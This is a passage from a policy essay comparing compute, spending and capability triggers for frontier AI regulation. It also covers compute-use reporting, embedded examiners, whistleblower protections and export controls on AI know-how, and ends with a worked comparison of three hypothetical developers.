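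Whether the threshold catches models needlessly depends on the capability chosen at the start of the test. If the concern is something the best models of 2023 could do, most competently built models above 10^25 can probably do it by now, and the serious errors are the capable models below the threshold that the law misses. If the concern is something only this year's leading models can do, most models between 10^25 and 10^26 lack it, and the law imposes duties on them needlessly.

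### The objection to a 10^25 threshold

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, has argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch too many companies. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that treated models above that threshold as frontier models. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

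Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. He pointed out that the threshold is about 100 times below the compute of the leading models. Complying with a safety law has fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb more easily than a start-up. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks has also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply.

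The charge about motive is hard to reconcile with the reaction of safety advocates, who attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that outside evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. The forecasts still support the point about reach, which doesn't depend on motive. About 50 models are expected to fall between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2026, and falling prices will bring in smaller companies.

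Adding a test for company size would answer much of Sacks's objection. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Few start-ups would meet either financial condition, so the objection is much stronger against a law that uses a compute threshold alone.

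A compute threshold is weakest where it treats a hundredfold difference in compute as a hundredfold difference in what a model can do. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 using less compute than the amount Sacks considers too low to regulate. In its framework, Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests a capability threshold for later. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company also wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year.

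### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of these errors. Heim and Koessler wanted a threshold only to select models for closer examination, and Kumar and Manning endorse it only for that purpose. Including a model needlessly then puts little burden on its developer if the first examination is short. The burden is much greater if crossing the threshold immediately triggers requirements for audits and published risk frameworks, the situation Sacks has in mind.

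A threshold still identifies frontier models well. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the models with the best scores used a lot of both training and inference compute, and Epoch AI calls compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, ten times even the American threshold. For the same reasons, Ord doesn't think regulators should abandon thresholds.

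Identifying frontier models also gives regulators early warning, because a new dangerous capability will usually appear first in a very large model. They can test for it there and start preparing for smaller models with the same capability. The warning may be short, since R1 followed the preview of o1 by only four months, and it is shorter still when a company keeps its best model for internal use.

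But the filter can't pass on a model trained with compute below the threshold, and lowering the threshold to catch more of these models also catches some needlessly. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would have caught o1 and GPT-5, but still not R1 or Kimi K2.5. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have caught all four, but also Falcon 180B, which in 2023 barely beat a Llama model trained with less than a quarter of its compute.

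## Designing triggers and reports that cover know-how

A law can cover some of what a compute threshold misses by basing its requirements on a developer's budget, its models' capabilities, its use of chips, or the people who do the work. Legislators and researchers have proposed versions of all four approaches since 2025.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for an entity-based trigger. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who has since worked for the White House and OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

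Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug company. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each product. A bank's products can become risky overnight because something has failed elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. If a frontier developer guards a powerful training method carelessly and a foreign government steals it, rules about how the developer handles its own models won't have helped. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology works with a weaker model that does.

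A spending trigger also avoids a problem with inherited know-how. Suppose a developer uses a model above the compute threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. A law based on compute has to specify whether the old model's requirements also apply to the new one, and whether it matters if human researchers did much of the work. A law based on spending covers the company either way.

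The duties could follow the same logic. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer report regularly on new capabilities. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, including a decision to use a new form of training or algorithmic design. That would cover algorithmic know-how directly, which the American state laws don't.

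Research spending includes experiments, bought data and researchers' pay, so this trigger covers all three kinds of intangible capital. But it measures them only by their cost, so it will catch a rich company whose research has gone badly. Measuring the spending also takes care. A draft statute by Ball counts accounting expenses "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and leaves out general overhead. On one reading, it would count none of the cost of a data centre that spends 45% of its time on research and 55% on serving customers.

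A company might also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball's draft addresses this by defining affiliates broadly, so that owning 25% of the votes in another company makes it an affiliate. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such schemes, and that an attempt would be obvious because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

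They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. The accounts of two Chinese companies suggest this is already a problem for a $1 billion trigger. Around mid-2025, Z.ai was spending about $360 million a year on R&D compute and staff, and MiniMax about $205 million. A year later, Z.ai was only months behind the frontier at hacking, though its spending had probably grown by then. A $300 million trigger would have covered Z.ai at its 2025 spending but not MiniMax, assuming American law could apply to either company.

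No practical spending trigger would catch a team that fine-tunes an open model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train a Qwen model on R1's answers. That much computing would cost about $540 at Heim and Koessler's price. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer for risks from behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of rules if only a manageable number of companies is involved, and better defences for critical infrastructure if the abilities spread further.

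Some proposals cover only developers that pass both a compute test and a spending test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Adding the spending test can only narrow the law's coverage. Heim and Koessler estimate that a single 10^26 FLOP run costs $70 million, so most developers that pass the compute test would also come close to passing the spending test.

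### Defining the frontier by what models can do

A capability-based definition covers a model because of what it can do, whether the ability came from more chips, better methods, better data or more skilled staff. In principle, it therefore accounts for the effects of every kind of intangible capital. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing body, write such a definition with industry's help, base it on abilities relevant to the harms the law aims to prevent, and update it regularly.

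The EU already comes closest to this. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, so even a quick amendment might take effect after rivals had copied a new method.

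Comparing models with the most advanced ones also introduces an ambiguity that Toner and Fist identified in 2023, after workshops on how to define frontier AI. "Frontier" can mean the field's most advanced models or all models above some level of danger. The first group stays small, but a model leaves it once better models appear, even though it is as dangerous as before, while the second group keeps growing. The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to cover a relatively small number of models, which is hard to reconcile with basing it on dangerous abilities that many developers will eventually reach.

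The main practical difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some of the worst risks may arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure. One version of California's SB 1047 tried to get round this by making coverage depend on whether a model was likely to match the performance of a large one. That leaves the developer to make the forecast, and a forecast based on earlier models would miss an unexpectedly good method.

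A regulator could instead base the trigger on the developer's previous model. If testing showed that model had a dangerous ability, the law would cover the next one from the start of training. This would work for established developers, but a newcomer's first capable model would still not be covered until someone tested it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Having the government run the tests would reduce this problem, but the government would have to pay for skilled testers and secure computers. Developers also publish far too many adapted models for the government to test them all, so it would need to choose, perhaps by starting with the open models that rank highest or that people download most.

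### Reporting how a company uses its chips

Most R&D compute goes to experiments and data, so a regulator could ask a company how it divides its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how such a report could work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They designed it to verify a slowdown in AI research, but it would be useful even without a slowdown.

Each company would keep a log of every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or program responsible. For a research job, the log would also link to the code and data, and identify any AI agent that launched the job and any agents the job started. For customer use, it would record whether the output was later used in training.

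The company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It would then sort the jobs by whether they could make models more capable, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Experiments on algorithms, data generation and filtering, and the training of stronger models would all count as capabilities work, as would in-house agents helping with any of these. In one invented example, the result looks like this:

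| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had labelled as having little effect on capabilities, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project would be about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). If the share was a twentieth, the chance would be about 79%. But the company writes the descriptions, so the auditor needs to see the code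 as well.

This kind of report shows how much effort a company puts into algorithmic know-how and data. The links between agents and experiments would also show how much of the research runs without people, which is one of the few ways to watch skill move from staff into software. But the figures can't show whether the company learned anything from its experiments. A company that learns from a rival's outputs would also report almost none of the compute that produced them.

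Dean and Larsen discuss cheating at length. A company could run experiments on outside chips that the log doesn't cover, or label capabilities work as something else. They think the basic version would fail under strong pressure to cheat, but that much stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

If that means 6% of all compute, it is still a lot for a large company. At OpenAI in 2024, 6% of the cloud bill was about $410 million, enough for nearly six runs of 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's price. An audit of this quality could establish what a company mostly does with its chips, but it couldn't rule out a large hidden training run.

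Dean and Larsen would first add the disclosure to the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move it into financial reports or regulation, where false statements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully once they can be held responsible for errors.

ARI proposes a narrower report on the automation of AI research. Covered developers would file confidential figures every quarter, including figures on how well people still oversee the work, and would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only a combined annual summary of the filings. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on an ARI framework for this in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

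### Putting observers inside the company

Written reports are a poor way to learn about tacit knowledge. A government examiner who spends months inside an AI company could pick some of it up by watching, as visitors did in Collins's laser study.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the outline as a minimum that states could exceed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit the inputs to developing frontier models and require a set level of human oversight. Most of these measures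 would take effect only after 18 months.

The two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations for verification. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, had called in September for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, which he described as one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have required the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted material (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*). The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That goes further than the Illinois audits due from 2028, which METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes as checks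 on procedure and not on whether the models are safe.

An evaluator who only tests finished models learns little about how the company made them. ARI therefore proposes examiners as well as evaluators. The examiners would study the company's safety practices continuously, just as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. To cover know-how, their remit would also have to include research meetings, failed experiments and the reasons for choosing one method over another, which a safety examiner might not see.

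The banking model has a mixed record. Dozens of federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan in 2012 when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. Examiners may also come to sympathise with the people they work beside, or hope the company will hire them. To place 20 examiners at each of five to ten AI companies, the government would need 100 to 200 people who understand frontier research, and it would have to compete with those companies to recruit them.

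Whistleblowers already have the understanding that a new examiner lacks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law, only that they had reported a security vulnerability or violation in good faith.

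*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, two groups that work on AI risk, would widen the bill's protections to cover reports of violations of state AI laws, people who help a colleague make a report, and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. The amendments would also extend the bill beyond employees and contractors to others whom a company has given access.

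These protections are common in frontier AI rules, though CSIS names New York's RAISE Act as an exception. The federal draft of June 2026 also included them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, dropped them in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd because the bill created a confidential channel for reporting incidents without protecting the employees most likely to use it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes the same complaint.

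Protecting whistleblowers costs the government very little, but it produces information only when someone decides to speak. It is also better suited to misconduct than to know-how. An engineer whose team has cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability tenfold has not seen a violation, and may not have seen a security vulnerability either. A law meant to uncover such discoveries would need to make them reportable.

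### How export law already controls knowledge

American law has long treated sharing some kinds of knowledge as an export. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, restrict "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The information can be in any form, including a conversation or what a visitor sees in a laboratory. Sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a *deemed export* to that person's country. A company may need a licence before it lets a Chinese engineer in California work on a listed technology, unless the engineer is a permanent resident or has asylum.

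US export controls reach tacit knowledge more directly than most AI laws do. In October 2022 the United States began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they brought no equipment or documents. Several Chinese chip companies soon lost American staff. At the same time, the government exempted deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, from its main new controls on advanced chips, so American companies didn't need a licence for many of their own engineers.

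The government has found it harder to apply export controls to AI methods. In 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling a long list of emerging technologies, including neural networks and reinforcement learning. In January 2020 it restricted one narrow kind of AI software, for analysing satellite and aerial images. In January 2025 it issued a rule that added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the control list, but not the methods that produced them. The next administration announced that May that it was rescinding the rule.

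A control list has to describe what it controls, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that describing a dangerous algorithm in advance is difficult and might reveal it. The regulations also exempt published information. When the United States restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s, the makers of the program PGP printed its source code as books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. The government relaxed the controls in 2000. A training method is usually much shorter than a program, so it would be even harder to contain once published.

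The record on deemed exports is also discouraging. In 2007 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and recommended replacing it, but the basic rule remains. Criminal cases against academics are rare. In the best known, John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009 for sharing data from an Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian students. He was convicted under a separate law on military exports.

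The main protection for open research is an exemption for fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A university laboratory can lose the exemption by accepting limits on what it publishes, and a company that keeps its methods secret rarely qualifies. Controls on AI methods would therefore apply mainly to private developers, but would also discourage universities from working with those companies.

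They could also drive away the people who have the knowledge. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated from papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 that 38% of top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, is a famous precedent. He lost his security clearance in 1950, and in 1955 the United States let him leave for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme.

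### Reporting know-how without giving it away

A detailed report on how a company trains its models would be as valuable to a rival or a foreign spy as to a regulator. In 2023 Toner and Fist supported a federal register of large models, an idea from a Carnegie Endowment commentary, and suggested that the register could include the models' design, training data and test results. Developers would send this information to the regulator securely, because publishing it could expose valuable intellectual property.

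Existing laws mostly deal with the conflict by limiting who can read the reports. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets they learned at work commit a crime. These rules prevent lawful disclosure, but they don't stop someone from breaking into the regulator's computers. An agency that held every frontier developer's training methods would be a better target than any single developer.

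A safer approach would be to report results and keep the methods on the company's own premises. For example, a developer could state that its current method needs a third as much compute as last year's to reach the same score on an agreed set of tests. An examiner could watch the company make the comparison, and the government would record only the compute-equivalent gain. The government could then track how quickly the company's know-how was growing while storing almost nothing that would help a thief copy it. As earlier comparisons show, the report would have to give the scale of the runs and the older method used as the reference.

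Dean and Larsen's design follows a similar principle. The company keeps the detailed log, and the public sees only totals. But the log would be a serious security risk because it would link code, data and results for every experiment, including those run by agents, and so gather much of the company's know-how in one place.

Examiners would also take tacit knowledge with them when they left. An examiner who had spent a year at each of three frontier developers would be very attractive to a fourth, and California law would do little to stop the move. The government could impose a waiting period before such a job, but that would make it harder to hire good examiners.

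Keeping reports secret also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the amount of detail in companies' published frameworks as one of California's important remaining choices. Companies could reasonably publish how much compute goes to each broad purpose and the results of dangerous-capability tests, while sharing measured efficiency gains only with the regulator. Few oversight decisions would require the training recipe itself.

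### Three developers, three triggers

Three hypothetical developers show how the triggers compare. The compute trigger is 10^25 FLOP. The spending trigger is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year. The capability trigger is at least one success in ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, like the one the UK AI Security Institute uses.

The large developer spends $6 billion a year on research and trains its best model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That model completes the attack in 90% of attempts. The efficient developer has an experienced team, spends $250 million a year and trains its model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model succeeds in 20% of attempts.

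The borrower spends $15 million a year. It downloads an open model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then uses another 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train it on a stronger model's answers. The resulting model succeeds 10% of the time.

| Developer | Compute trigger | Spending trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Caught before training | Caught before training | Caught after training |
| Efficient | Missed | Missed | Caught after training, with 89% probability |
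| Borrower | Missed, even counting the open model's compute | Missed | Caught after training, with 65% probability |

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten, in which case the test misses the borrower. Thirty attempts would cut that chance to 4%. Both figures assume that someone tests the model, which is least likely for the borrower.

The compute and spending triggers catch the same company here, but their results would differ if the large developer changed its strategy. Suppose it spent most of its $6 billion on experiments and then trained a very efficient model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute trigger would miss that model, but the spending trigger would still catch the company. The spending trigger is therefore most useful when a rich developer uses its know-how to make smaller models, as OpenAI did to some extent with GPT-5.

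Changing the thresholds helps less with the efficient developer and the borrower. A spending trigger of $200 million would catch the efficient developer, but also any less capable company of the same size. The borrower's extra training costs about $14,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, so the borrower would escape even New York's original clause on distillation, which applied only to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for it. Counting the stronger model's compute would catch the borrower if that model took more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the borrower and the regulator might not know how much it took.

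How a law combines the triggers matters as much as where it sets them. Here the efficient developer and the borrower meet neither the compute test nor the spending test, so they stay outside the law whether it requires both, as ARI proposes, or only one. Adding a capability test that is sufficient on its own would bring both in, but only once their models existed. If the borrower had already published its weights, the regulator could place duties on the company but could not recall the model.
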